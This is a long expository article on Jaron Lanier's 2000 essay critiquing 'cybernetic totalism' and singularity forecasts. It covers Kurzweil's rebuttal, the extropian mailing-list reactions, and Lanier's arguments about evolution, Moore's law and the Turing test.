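# Jaron Lanier's critique of "cybernetic totalism" and singularity inevitability (2000)

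## What Lanier was answering in 2000, and how the exchange unfolded

The website Edge.org published *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay by the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in September 2000. Lanier wrote it against the view, then common among prominent technologists, that people, minds and cultures are fundamentally information processing, and that computers would soon overtake humanity because their speed was growing exponentially. He called this view "cybernetic totalism" and its prediction about computers an "eschatology", a doctrine about the end of history. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the historian of technology George Dyson replied within weeks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) Lanier had singled out, replied the following summer.

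### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

The forecast began with Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Moore, who later co-founded Intel, lengthened the interval to two years in 1975. Other writers turned this into a looser rule about computing power at a given price, which is what Lanier meant by "Moore's law". He put the doubling at "every year and a half or so". At that rate, computing power doubles twenty times in thirty years, so a computer bought in 2030 should run about a million times faster than one bought for the same money in 2000. Over ten years the factor is about 100.

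The result depends heavily on the doubling interval. Doubling every two years gives a factor of about 33,000 over thirty years, while doubling every year, the pace Kurzweil claimed for the turn of the century, gives about a billion. Lanier did not dispute the millionfold figure. He thought such a machine might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years and that it was reasonable to wonder whether it could do everything a human brain does.

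Kurzweil needed a broader principle than Moore's law, because he expected chip makers to run out of room to shrink transistors by 2019. He called it the law of accelerating returns. An early statement appears in his summary of a planned book, *The Singularity Is Near*, which Molloy (2001), in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, copied to the mailing list of the extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s. Kurzweil reasoned that an evolutionary process uses the best methods of one stage to build the next, so each stage takes less time than the one before. He also argued that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself increases. In his account, every technique eventually runs out of potential, but engineers then switch to a different one and the growth continues.

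Kurzweil's main example was computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that it had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year after that. In *One Half of an Argument*, his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) listed five technologies that had driven this growth in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

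In the précis he extended the same curve beyond computers, from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion to the World Wide Web, and concluded that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. On that basis, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a steady ten-year doubling compounds to about 15,000 years, but the estimate depends on progress being a single quantity that someone has measured.

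### The singularity

In mathematics and physics, a "singularity" is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Kurzweil traced the term's use for human history to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s reportedly spoke of accelerating technology approaching an "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism, the "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines design their own successors without human help. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term. He used it in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), and in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium he tied it to the arrival of entities with greater than human intelligence.

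The people Lanier had in mind expected different things. Vinge, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016), thought the singularity was inevitable and was deeply ambivalent about it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had written in *Mind Children* (1988) of intelligent robots as humanity's descendants, who would in time replace it. Kurzweil was cheerful about the singularity, which he described as a nearly vertical stretch of an exponential curve. It would look like a rupture to people living through it, although every growth rate would stay finite. He expected people to merge with their machines, so civilisation would still be human afterwards. He also thought he could say a good deal about life after the singularity, while others held that nobody could see past it.

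*The Age of Spiritual Machines* has only one footnote on the "Technological Singularity", and Lanier's essay does not use the word. He wrote instead of a "criticality", perhaps around 2020, after which being human would be impossible or unrecognisably different. The extropians recognised the idea at once, and Fehlinger (2000), in *A harrumph at the Singularity*, told their mailing list that Lanier was criticising "Singularitarian thinking (as it is known around here)". The label fits most of the essay's last part, though Lanier also had in mind Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the idea of molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves.

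### Bill Joy's alarm

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had brought the forecast to a wide public five months before Lanier's essay, with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy believed the forecast and hated it. Harvey Blume, writing in *The American Prospect*, thought the alarm carried extra weight because it came from a programmer of legendary reputation. He summarized Joy's worry as the fear that engineers could make some of the most outlandish digital dreams come true.

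Lanier retold Joy's fears as two scenarios. In one, computers reach the power of human brains, learn to manufacture at the molecular scale, reproduce and improve themselves, and eventually clear humanity away as people clear a forest for a housing development. In the other, the machines don't attack anyone, but cheap software that can model drugs and genes allows a single malicious person to design an epidemic aimed at one race. Joy proposed "relinquishment," meaning that researchers should give up certain lines of work because he thought the knowledge itself was too dangerous.

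Joy and Kurzweil agreed about what was technically feasible, though conference organisers liked to pair them as pessimist and optimist. Kurzweil rejected relinquishment but, by his own account in the précis, usually ended up defending Joy on feasibility. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that progress would accelerate and the work would take only twenty-five.

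The best-known quarrel about the future of computing in 2000 was between two men who agreed that the singularity was coming. Lanier disputed that assumption. He accepted the projected growth in hardware power and expected technology to bring huge and sudden changes, but he doubted that software would keep up. He also objected to any account in which machines, rather than people making particular decisions, determined the outcome. He feared that new technology would divide the very rich from everyone else until they were almost separate species, but he did not expect computers to take over.

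### Lanier, Edge and the missing half

Lanier was hard to dismiss as an outsider. *Artificial Stupidity*, Cave's profile from around the time of the essay, reports that he entered college at 15. Blume and Kurzweil both credit him with coining the term "virtual reality". In the mid-1980s, still in his twenties, he founded VPL, which Blume calls the first business to try to put the idea into practice. He later consulted for Citibank, Kodak and the US Department of Defense. By 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a project to let people in different places meet over the Internet in a shared simulated room. He was also a working musician.

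Lanier's essay also appeared in an insiders' venue. Edge.org belonged to John Brockman, a literary agent whose clients included Dennett and the biologist Richard Dawkins. It grew out of the Reality Club, which Edge describes as an informal gathering of intellectuals that met from 1981 to 1996 in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts, investment banks and living rooms. Members presented their work expecting the others to challenge it. Brockman moved the club online in 1997, and from then on "Reality Club" meant the comments that invited contributors wrote under an essay. Edge had run a piece by Moravec in July 2000 (Edge, 2000). Lanier addressed his essay to Edge's respondents, many of whom, he wrote, were as responsible for the computer revolution as anyone. He asked what Dawkins and Dennett made of the coming cataclysm, which he thought followed from their view of the world.

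The title is an apology of sorts for publishing only the attack. A whole manifesto would also have described and promoted the "lovely global flowering of computer culture" that Lanier said was already growing up, mostly without the technological elites and implicitly against their ideas. He promised that part for later. He did not want readers to think he had gloomily rejected digital technology, and wrote that he was more delighted than ever to be working in computer science.

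### The exchange, September 2000 to August 2001

In the essay, Lanier reused material from two of his earlier pieces, one in *CIO Magazine* and one, in German, in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a newspaper that regularly covered the Edge circle.

*One Half of a Manifesto* appears to have been first published on Edge in September 2000, the date given in a note on a later reprint, *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (Lanier, 2000). Kurzweil's *One Half an Argument*, as it now stands on Edge, quotes a comment that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made on 25 September. On 29 September, Leitl (2000), in *Lanier's losing his edge?*, pasted the essay into a message to the extropians, complaining that Edge had split it across fourteen web pages. Edge's page is now dated 10 November 2000 and its index gives 11 November, but these dates may belong to a later version of the page, which now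 includes Lanier's answers to his commenters.

The extropians disagreed about Lanier's essay from the first day. Leitl granted that Lanier was "not stupid" but said he had already spotted several non sequiturs. Hours later Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Lanier's losing his edge?*, called the essay an excellent summary of the phenomenon and predicted that the name "cybernetic totalism" would never catch on. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, published a harsher response, *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, in which an editor there summarised the argument, uncharitably by his own admission, as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded."

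Thirteen people commented on Edge, including the physicists Freeman Dyson, Lee Smolin and Philip W. Anderson, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, and Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, whom Lanier had criticised by name. Brooks called Lanier a "closet Searlean", after the philosopher John Searle, who holds that running a program can never by itself amount to understanding. By 22 October the discussion had spread to humanities scholars. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, sent long extracts from George Dyson and Dennett to an academic mailing list. His copy of the list of commenters lacks Anderson, who presumably commented later.

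Dawkins does not appear among the thirteen. Dennett did answer, and at least part of his answer bears on the question Lanier had put to him. Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, reports that Dennett thought expecting cell repair to bring physical immortality soon was a foolish technocratic fantasy that badly underestimated the complexities of life. Dennett was critical of Lanier's essay as well as the more extravagant forecasts, and in the same reply he told Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism".

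Kurzweil was not among the commenters either. He came into the exchange because he and Lanier happened to speak back to back at an event in Atlanta while Lanier was drafting his responses. Lanier wrote about him separately in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2000), which Edge published on 20 November. It describes Kurzweil's slides, which showed a curve of computing power beginning with mechanical calculators and another that put the Cambrian explosion and modern technology on a single line, all under the heading of a "countdown" to the singularity. Lanier was now answering the law of accelerating returns itself, whereas his September essay had dealt mainly with Moore's law. *Wired*, which had run Joy's article in April, printed a shorter version of the manifesto in its December issue, without the Reality Club's comments.

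Kurzweil's reply came out in the summer of 2001. Edge dates the text 29 July, and Edge 88, the edition that carried it, also gives the date 4 August. On 30 July Kurzweil's own website, KurzweilAI.net, reprinted Lanier's postscript and the opening of the manifesto, with links to the rebuttal. In the Edge version, and in the copies that Leitl and McCarty made in the autumn of 2000, the fifth belief on Lanier's list is that Moore's law will accelerate the qualitative as well as the quantitative side of information systems. In the KurzweilAI.net version it will do so "inexorably", a difference that matters when quoting Lanier on inevitability.

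Kurzweil modelled his title on Lanier's and opened with their points of agreement. He rejected the label of cybernetic totalist but accepted one of Lanier's six objections, to people who deny or belittle subjective experience. He also complained that Lanier had picked up on only half of what he said in Atlanta. He took the half that Lanier had not written to be their shared enthusiasm for what computers could do for people, and remarked that it was "not entirely clear sometimes" whether Bill Joy had another half.

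## The six beliefs and the charge that they form an ideology

Lanier built the half that he did publish around a numbered list, which he called a "partial roster" of what his colleagues believed. In plain words, a cybernetic totalist holds that:

1. Information processing is the best and final way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than patterns of information.
3. Subjective experience, or what it feels like to be someone, either does not exist or does not matter, because it is a side effect.
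4. Evolution as Darwin described it, or something like it, is the best account of all creativity and culture, and not just of biology.
5. Moore's law will make information systems better, as well as faster and bigger.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, so that living things and matter become as easy to alter as software. Computers will then overwhelm people, bringing on the "criticality" expected around 2020.

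The word "cybernetic" comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in the 1940s compared a helmsman steering a ship with a device like a thermostat, which measures the temperature and uses the reading to correct itself. Lanier thought this was one of the most powerful metaphors ever expressed, and he didn't want readers to confuse Wiener's science with the dogma he was criticizing. He added "totalism" to describe treating a great metaphor as the only one.

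### From the first five beliefs to the sixth

Lanier wrote that the first five beliefs "must precede acceptance" of the sixth. He never set the steps out in order, but his remarks under each heading together form an argument. Every version of the forecast depends on artificial intelligence, because the forecasters expect computers to design their successors, each generation faster than the last. Someone has to write the program that starts this process, and Lanier thought humans had shown no sign of being able to write it. The forecast therefore requires computers to become smart without a programmer.

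The first five beliefs make that seem reasonable. If a person is only a pattern of information, a computer could in principle hold the same pattern. If experience is unreal or unimportant, nobody can object that the computer would lack it. Fabulich, the extropian who had praised the essay as a summary, made a similar argument as a believer. He wrote that experience might not exist, might exist without affecting anything, or might simply come along with whatever people would call intelligence. In each case it stops being "the only significant philosophical obstacle to artificial intelligence".

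The remaining two beliefs explain how programs could become intelligent. If evolution accounts for all creativity, nobody has to understand intelligence to produce it. A programmer can let programs vary at random, keep the ones that do best and repeat. If Moore's law raises quality along with quantity, faster chips will let this process turn mediocre programs into brilliant ones without any new ideas. Lanier wrote that some colleagues imagined a neural network, a program that learns from data, running on an ordinary Linux machine until it grew big and fast enough to have a moment of insight and rewrite its own operating system.

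He also had a psychological explanation for the appeal of the first belief. In the 1970s he had worked around early computer graphics, and he remembered the feeling that programmers had in effect created all possible images, since any picture was now a reshuffling of the same bits. He thought that once people have captured a whole class of things in this way, they lose interest in its individual members. His example was the "meme", Dawkins's term for an idea that spreads from mind to mind like a virus. Someone who sees culture as memes can claim to understand it better than humanities scholars do, without learning much about the culture of a particular time or place.

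### Darwin as the programmer

Lanier thought the forecast would have a large gap without the fourth belief. He wrote that anyone who expects computers to become smart merely by becoming fast must invoke a *deus ex machina*, the god lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot in some Greek plays, "and it has a beard". He meant Darwin, whose theory is invoked to explain how computers will get software that nobody knows how to write.

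Lanier said he was not a creationist, and he thought evolution had been enough to produce people. He accused his colleagues of laziness because they had stopped trying to understand the problem and were waiting for software to evolve itself.

His main argument was that evolution is "brilliant at optimizing, but stupid at strategizing". Natural selection favours a change only if it helps more or less straight away. Small improvements can pile up until every further small change makes things worse, even though a quite different design would do better. Mathematicians call this a "local minimum", like a hollow where a ball comes to rest while a deeper one lies over the next ridge. Lanier wrote that evolution has made superb feet, claws and fins but never a wheel, although animals would benefit from one in plenty of places. People did invent the wheel, so perhaps rational thought can do something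 that evolution cannot, even if evolution produced the brains that do it.

Kurzweil gave three answers to Lanier's wheel example. Wheel-like structures do exist in living things, at the scale of proteins. Wheels are of little use without roads. And evolution did produce wheels, indirectly, by producing a species that makes them. The first two answers damage the example, because Lanier had written that wheels had not appeared even once, and an animal's lack of a part it could barely use is poor evidence of bad strategy. The third is a weaker reply because, if everything people invent counts as evolution's work, evolution explains the wheel only by definition and does not explain how people thought of it. Lanier had himself suggested that similar processes might guide both hands and DNA, with hands just having access to different inventions. He claimed only that it was premature to be certain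 of this.

Kurzweil agreed with Lanier on the practical question. He wrote that Lanier "worries correctly" that a purely evolutionary program would get stuck in local minima, and that nobody should expect human-level intelligence simply to evolve inside a huge one. But he complained that Lanier had ignored his actual plan, which was to reverse-engineer the human brain. Researchers would work out how each of its several hundred regions processes information, build models that do the same and combine them with other methods. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. Under this plan, engineers would copy a design that evolution had already produced.

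Fabulich also wouldn't rely on Darwinian evolution to write code. He wanted a more complex algorithm and was sure one existed, reasoning that creativity happens under the laws of physics, so some computer must be capable of it. His argument is that such a program is possible, but he offers no way to find it, which was Lanier's complaint.

Lanier also had some evidence. By 2000 researchers had spent more than a decade trying to evolve programs, work he had joined in and enjoyed. They had produced impressive isolated results but nothing that improved software in general. George Dyson took the opposite view on Edge and welcomed faulty code as the material from which digital life would grow. According to McCarty, George's father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, compared this comment with the end of his own book *Origins of Life*, but McCarty gives no details of the comparison.

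The essay also argues against the idea that evolution has a direction. Lanier's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, thought that people had more of some hard-to-define quality, roughly complexity or organisation, than single cells, and that future creatures might have more still. Lanier leaned towards the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who held that evolution tends at most towards greater variety and that humans are one accidental product of a blind search. Lanier added that people could not recognise a "more evolved" successor anyway, because they would judge it by human standards, as owners judge their pets at a dog show. This is a fair point against anyone who ranks species by how evolved they are. It is weaker against the sixth belief as Joy feared it, because people could notice a machine eliminating humanity without assessing its inner life.

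### What makes the beliefs an ideology

Lanier did not think that an interest in any of these ideas made someone an ideologue. He said he loved Darwin, and he found it true, and sometimes beautiful, that one can think of a person as a gene's way of making more genes, as Dawkins does. But he complained that his colleagues "confuse the viability of a perspective with its triumphant superiority". The anthropologist Steve Barnett had pointed out to him that one could just as reasonably call a person excrement's way of making more excrement. That December, a reader on the discussion site MetaFilter (2000) made the same point about the essay's subject, arguing that people had compared the universe to clockwork and the soul to electricity, that they were now comparing everything to computers, and that each analogy breaks down somewhere.

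Lanier's comparison with Marx concerns the claim to be a complete theory. He thought the greatest crime of Marxism was less that much of it was false than that it claimed to be the only path to understanding life. He saw the same ambition in "campus imperialism", his name for an academic discipline's habit of claiming to contain all its rivals. A complete theory can also explain away the people who reject it. Lanier's example was *A Natural History of Rape* (2000), by the evolutionary theorists Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer. By his account, they suggested that their critics were displaying a belief in altruism because such displays attract mates. He replied that evolutionary psychologists should then breed themselves out of the population. Fabulich thought Lanier had misread the field as saying that rape is good because it is natural, but Lanier's complaint in the passage is that a Darwinian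 story can support nearly any position.

Marxism also supplies the parallel for "historical predestination", the idea that history has a fixed course that people can recognise but not alter. Lanier wrote that the cybernetic eschatology shared this doctrine with some of history's worst ideologies. Harvey Blume, reviewing the essay in The American Prospect, traced the doctrine to the fourth belief. He reasoned that if evolution is an algorithm, a big-brained animal was more or less bound to appear, and artificial intelligence was bound to follow. That argument would fail if humans arose by accident, as Gould held. But an algorithm with random inputs can produce a different result each time it runs, so Dennett and Dawkins could call evolution algorithmic without thinking that it had to produce people, let alone computers. The predestination in the forecast comes mostly from the exponential curves.

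Lanier mentions Freud only to compare influence. He thought that evolutionary psychology, artificial intelligence and the worship of Moore's law might together "catch on in a big way", as Freud and Marx had in their times. They might even go further, because their believers were also building the technology. Marxists had to persuade or coerce people, but programmers can build an assumption about what people are into everyday software, where it affects users whether or not they have heard the theory. This is the most original part of the charge, and it doesn't depend on the singularity arriving.

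Lanier then argued that the ideology could cause suffering for millions of people, but the essay gives this claim little support. Blume noted that bad software and overconfident engineers hardly seemed to justify comparisons with history's worst ideologies. He thought Lanier's real horror was genetic engineering, where bad software would keep treatments so expensive that only the rich could have them. That could happen even in a society where nobody held any of the six beliefs. Blume also remarked that Dennett might be the closest thing the movement had to a Marx, but that it had no Lenin. Kurzweil denied that the fear of mass suffering followed from Lanier's argument, since technology had brought both suffering and liberation in the twentieth century and, he thought, more liberation than suffering.

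Blume thought the warning against totalism was the most distinctive thing in Lanier's essay, and complained that respondents had passed over it to "haggle with him over practical matters". They may have done so because the question of whether software will improve has an answer, while Lanier said that disputes over the first belief depend partly on "taste and faith".

### Whether the label bears on the truth of the forecast

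Calling the singularity an eschatology leaves open whether it will happen, because a belief can be true even if it attracts fanatics or people hold it for bad reasons. Some admirers think Lanier showed more than this. The physicist Lee Smolin, who commented twice under the essay on Edge, endorsed Lanier's later book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) on its back cover. Wood (2010), in a critical post titled *On the undue adulation for 'You are not a gadget'*, quotes Smolin as saying that Lanier "convincingly shows" human-like intelligence in digital computers to be a fantasy, but the ideology charge could not establish that.

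The charge affects how much weight the believers' agreement deserves. Lanier reported that many of his friends and colleagues accepted some version of the coming cataclysm. Their agreement would count for much more if each had examined the evidence separately than if they held the belief because it was pleasing, flattered their profession and went unquestioned among their peers. Lanier argued that they held it for these reasons, and he thought the first of the six beliefs was so basic to his circle that nobody stated it any more.

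The same test applies to Lanier, as he partly admitted. He imagined a "circle of empathy" around each person, with the things inside it deserving respect, rights and treatment as near-equals, and the things outside deserving less. He left computers out of his own circle for practical, aesthetic and political reasons, but said the decision ultimately rested on faith. Fabulich found this intolerable. He asked Lanier to imagine androids that do not know they are androids, go to school and work, fall in love and make sacrifices for their families. He wrote that shutting them out by right of birth was bigotry. Lanier offers no argument against this case beyond his declared faith.

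Kurzweil liked Lanier's phrase "circle of empathy" but took it to mean the uncertain boundary of what a person counts as "me". Later in his reply he used it in Lanier's sense, asking whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle, given that computers could already emulate clusters of them. He also said Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's phrase for the way people absorbed in today's difficulties fail to see where their field is going. Each man thus attributed the other's opinion to temperament, which is not evidence about computers in 2030.

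Lanier knew the forecast needed a separate reply. He suspected that the forecasters had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which crash and resist improvement, and he asked readers to judge this point apart from his "admittedly provocative positions on the first five" beliefs. The two are not quite as separate as he suggested, because most of his case about real computers appears under the fifth belief. He could have said that the software argument does not depend on his positions on the first four.

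### Whether the forecast needs the other beliefs

A reader can reject most of the list and still expect the sixth belief to come true. Machines would need to be capable to redesign matter and displace people, but the forecast doesn't depend on whether they would feel anything, so the third belief is unnecessary. The second is stronger than the forecast requires, since someone might think that people have souls and also that a machine without one could outdo them at engineering. The first is a view about how best to understand reality, and a person can expect powerful computers without holding it.

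Fabulich's defence of the first belief shows how easily a modest claim turns into a large one. He argued that science accepts only theories that make precise quantitative predictions, and that a powerful enough computer can simulate any such theory. In his view, nobody could describe laws of physics that no computer could simulate, so a pragmatist need not worry about them. If he is right, a computer could in principle simulate a marriage or a war down to the last particle, and the forecast needs only this modest claim. But the simulation would not necessarily be the best way to understand the marriage or the war, and Lanier objected to the word "best".

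The fourth belief matters to people who expect intelligence to evolve inside computers, but Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain doesn't depend on it. Fabulich mentioned another approach that doesn't need it, "uploading", which means transferring a human mind to a computer. The forecast does need some version of the fifth belief, because hardware changes little without software of the right quality to run on it.

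Lanier and Fabulich put the steps in a different order. Lanier describes forecasters who rely on Moore's law to improve software until it becomes intelligent. Fabulich thought the fifth belief was false in 2000 and would become true only after someone had put human-level intelligence into a computer. Faster hardware would then mean more minds working faster on improving software, and the singularity would follow. He allowed that improving minds might turn out to be fundamentally hard, in which case the changes would come gradually and only historians would notice how large they had been. His version avoids the charge of expecting intelligence from speed alone, but it doesn't explain how the first human-level program would arise, and Lanier's doubts about software apply fully to that step.

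The implication also fails in the other direction, from the earlier beliefs to the sixth. Lanier thought that the forecasts of Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler followed "directly and, it would seem, inevitably" from the worldview of Dawkins and Dennett. Yet Du Pasquier reported that Dennett, who had written that humans are "a sort of robot", was scornful of near-term immortality through cell repair. This shows that an eminent defender of the earlier beliefs did not feel bound to accept every prediction made in their name. It does not show that Dennett rejected the whole of the sixth belief, since immortality is only one item in it.

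### Whether anyone held all six

Lanier did not claim that his opponents formed a unified block "all of whom think exactly the same thoughts". Kurzweil, his chief example, wrote of "cybernetic totalists" such as himself, but added in parentheses that he did not accept the description. Kurzweil and Fabulich discussed enough of the six beliefs to allow a comparison.

| Belief | Kurzweil | Fabulich |
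|---|---|---|
| 1. Information is the best key to reality | Partly: science cannot settle questions of consciousness, so philosophy or religion has a role | Yes: any physics that people can state, a computer can simulate |
| 2. People are only patterns | Computers will emulate the whole brain; no instrument could prove that the result is conscious | Yes, with qualifications: a machine that acts like a person in all relevant ways should count as one |
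| 3. Experience is unreal or unimportant | No: consciousness is the most important question about what exists | Unimportant, rather than unreal |
| 4. Evolution explains all creativity | Technology continues evolution, but evolved programs alone will not reach human intelligence | "Marginally", thanks to the words "or something like it" |
| 5. Moore's law improves quality | Software improves exponentially, though more slowly than hardware | Not yet; it will once computers match human intelligence |
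| 6. Computers overtake people | Hardware by 2020, software around 2030, machine intelligence dominant perhaps by 2040 or 2050 | Some time after the fifth comes true, and possibly not soon |

Kurzweil sincerely disagreed with the third belief. He wrote that a world with no one to experience it might as well not exist. He thought that some people dismiss experience because nobody can measure it, and that they can then build a consistent scientific picture without it. Lanier had encountered this position in debates with Dennett. His opponents would tell him that experience is an illusion, produced because one part of the human machine has to model the rest. He would answer that an illusion is itself an experience. He came to wonder aloud whether some of them had any inner life, but later decided that they did and that they enjoyed annoying people.

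Kurzweil also rejected the word "doom", calling the developments he foresaw "neither utopian nor dystopian" and a continuation of evolution. But he then described evolution as moving towards ever greater intelligence, beauty and love, qualities that people ascribe without limit to God, and concluded that it was moving "in a spiritual direction". This strongly supports Lanier's use of religious vocabulary, at least in Kurzweil's case.

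Blume left open whether Dawkins held all six beliefs. A MetaFilter reader thought one contributor to the Edge discussion was a totalist but had forgotten which. On this evidence, cybernetic totalism is a composite, and neither Kurzweil nor Fabulich held all six beliefs as Lanier worded them. That weakens the claim that the beliefs interlock, since people accepted or rejected them separately. It does not make the composite a caricature, because a whole mailing list recognised it.

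### The extropians read about themselves

The extropians had begun discussing the essay before Leitl posted its text. On 26 September 2000 Molloy (2000) quoted another member, Greg Burch, who was struck that Lanier could write an extended and fairly well-informed critique of transhumanism and extropianism without using either word. Molloy agreed that the target was the ideas of Kurzweil, Moravec, Drexler and Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains, but called the essay a "whining diatribe" by a man whose computer kept failing. In *Cybernetic Totalism?*, Alambar (2000) reported finding the essay through the technology pages of a San Jose newspaper, called it "more of a 'hit piece'" and asked whether anyone was writing a rebuttal. The Foresight Institute editor who had mocked the essay had a personal grievance. He said that Lanier had once told him his extropianism was "contaminated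 by compassion and humility", and still seemed to assume that people who looked forward to a posthuman future must hate humanity.

Sandberg (2000) replied to Alambar in *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, more mildly than Alambar may have hoped. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist and one of the list's more careful writers, took Lanier to be attacking the "unconsidered" form of the ideology, and agreed with him to some extent. He admitted to having produced some of the "badly thought out fluff" himself. His worry about what would happen if powerful technology met ideas about "some technocalyptic manifest destiny" was close to Lanier's own. But he thought the attack missed in many places, especially where Lanier dismissed artificial intelligence. He still expected people to cite the essay widely, and wanted someone to write a good rebuttal or, better, another half of a manifesto.

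Replying to him a day later, Bryan Moss (2000) went further. He read Lanier as saying that fully autonomous machines are no use to anyone, like a car company that makes only self-driving cars without passengers, and that evolving a brain teaches nobody how brains work. On this reading, if artificial intelligence has no merit as technology or science, people must want it for a quasi-religious reason. The first premise is weak, as Sandberg pointed out, because a software agent can be very useful without being totally autonomous. Sandberg partly accepted the conclusion, though, and thought that a "spiritual drive" to be an agent of evolution probably lay behind some of the work.

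Moss called the essay "very confused" and said it had confirmed his own doubts about transhumanism. He thought Moravec and de Garis were wrong to treat their "mind children" as inevitable, because people would soon be able to choose what to preserve of themselves and so needed to know what was worth preserving. He thought wanting to live forever was no answer until one could say what "I" stood for. Sandberg agreed and said he would welcome more discussion of such questions on the list.

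## The argument that people lower themselves to make machines look intelligent

Bryan Moss understood Lanier to be saying that artificial intelligence has no merit as a technology. Lanier gave his reasons in his discussion of the second belief, that people are only patterns of information, and began with the Turing test.

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the person. If judges cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing meant the test to replace the question "can machines think?". Lanier made the proposal sound bolder, writing that Turing would grant a winning computer the "moral and intellectual status of personhood". He also wondered whether Turing had imagined sentient machines to escape from the hormone treatment that the British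 courts imposed on him for homosexuality. The dates don't fit, since Turing published the test two years before his conviction.

### Two explanations for one result

When the judge in a Turing test cannot tell the machine from the human, people usually conclude that the machine has risen to the human level. Lanier thought it "equally valid" to conclude that "the human had become less intelligent, less human-like". The result does not show which of them has changed.

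Lanier had made this argument earlier, in two undated essays on his website. They are evidently from the mid-1990s, since they discuss Microsoft's "Bob" and Apple's Newton as new products. In *Agents of Alienation*, he treated the Turing test as a flawed experiment. Everyone assumes that people start out smarter and more flexible than computers, and the experimenter then looks for a change in how well people can tell the two apart. But if people are the most flexible part of the experiment, they may be what changed. In *1000 Words on Why I Don't Believe in Machine Consciousness*, he argued more briefly that the experimenter measures only the similarity between people and computers.

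Lanier's argument is sound for a single result but weaker against a series of results, because an experimenter can use the same judges throughout. If they easily spot an old program and fail to spot a new one, a decline in the judges cannot explain the difference. Some abilities also don't depend on a judge's impression, such as those of the programs Kurzweil listed, which read electrocardiograms, examined blood cells and routed phone calls. Lanier would probably have granted this. He thought a program presented as a plain tool could do anything a "smart" program could, and he objected to presenting programs as smart.

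### Credit scores, Word and the Newton

Lanier thought that people were already losing small Turing tests every day, whenever they put up with stupid software. His main example was the American credit rating, in which a program uses a person's financial record to estimate whether they will repay a loan. Americans know roughly what improves the rating, so some borrow money they don't need to raise it. The program then seems to have judged them well, but they have rearranged their finances to suit it. Lanier added that lenders kept trusting the ratings during an "epidemic of personal bankruptcies" in prosperous times.

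The example shows people adapting to a crude program, but it doesn't show them becoming stupid. Someone who takes out a loan to get a better mortgage later is acting sensibly, because lenders use the rating. The behaviour also doesn't require anyone to believe that the program is intelligent, since a bank clerk with a paper checklist could produce it. The bankruptcies are also poor evidence, because Lanier gave no figures on how well the ratings predicted them, and lenders may knowingly lend to risky customers at high interest.

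His other example was Microsoft Word, which guessed what users wanted to type and changed it for them. Lanier wrote that almost everyone he asked hated these features, and that he had never met a Microsoft engineer who could turn them off completely on Lanier's computer, which ran the 1998 Macintosh version, although this was supposed to be possible. These users had not lowered their standards. They knew the software was bad but were stuck with it. Any damage from belief in artificial intelligence would have come through the programmers, and Lanier offered no evidence of what they believed.

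One of Lanier's examples was the Newton, a handheld computer whose owners, he said, contorted themselves to take simple notes and favoured tasks that fitted its database, such as "Call Mom!". He argued that people adapt to programs in five steps. First, they defer to a program because its makers call it smart. Next, they begin to think of it as a person, and then to think of themselves as being like the program. They limit themselves to its categories, so that music becomes whatever MIDI, a standard code for musical notes, can represent. Finally, if the program keeps a model of its user, they start to behave in ways the model can handle.

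The move from "it is like me" to "I am like it" is the weakest of these steps. Lanier called it "unavoidable psychological algebra", but many people talk to a dog as if it were human without starting to think of themselves as dogs. He supported the other steps with observation but did not test them.

### Artificial intelligence as a belief system

Lanier concluded from these cases that artificial intelligence is better understood as a belief system than as a technology. He complained that the field kept selling poorly designed software under new names, first "expert systems" and later "intelligent agents." In the 1990s, an agent meant a program that would learn a person's tastes and choose news or messages for them. Lanier thought a filter that users could inspect and edit might do exactly the same job. He argued that once users can see and change the rules, nothing autonomous is left, so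 the agent had existed only in their minds.

Lanier thought that believing machines are intelligent leads to worse software. People who see a program as a dumb tool will criticise it when it is hard to use, and its designers can then improve it, but people who see it as intelligent are more likely to defer to it and blame themselves, so the designers get no criticism to act on. *1000 Words on Why I Don't Believe in Machine Consciousness* contains the full argument, which the manifesto shortens to the claim that people who believe in artificial intelligence are more likely to put up with bad software. Lanier also called agents the work of lazy programmers, because a clear interface for searching a huge amount of information is much harder to write.

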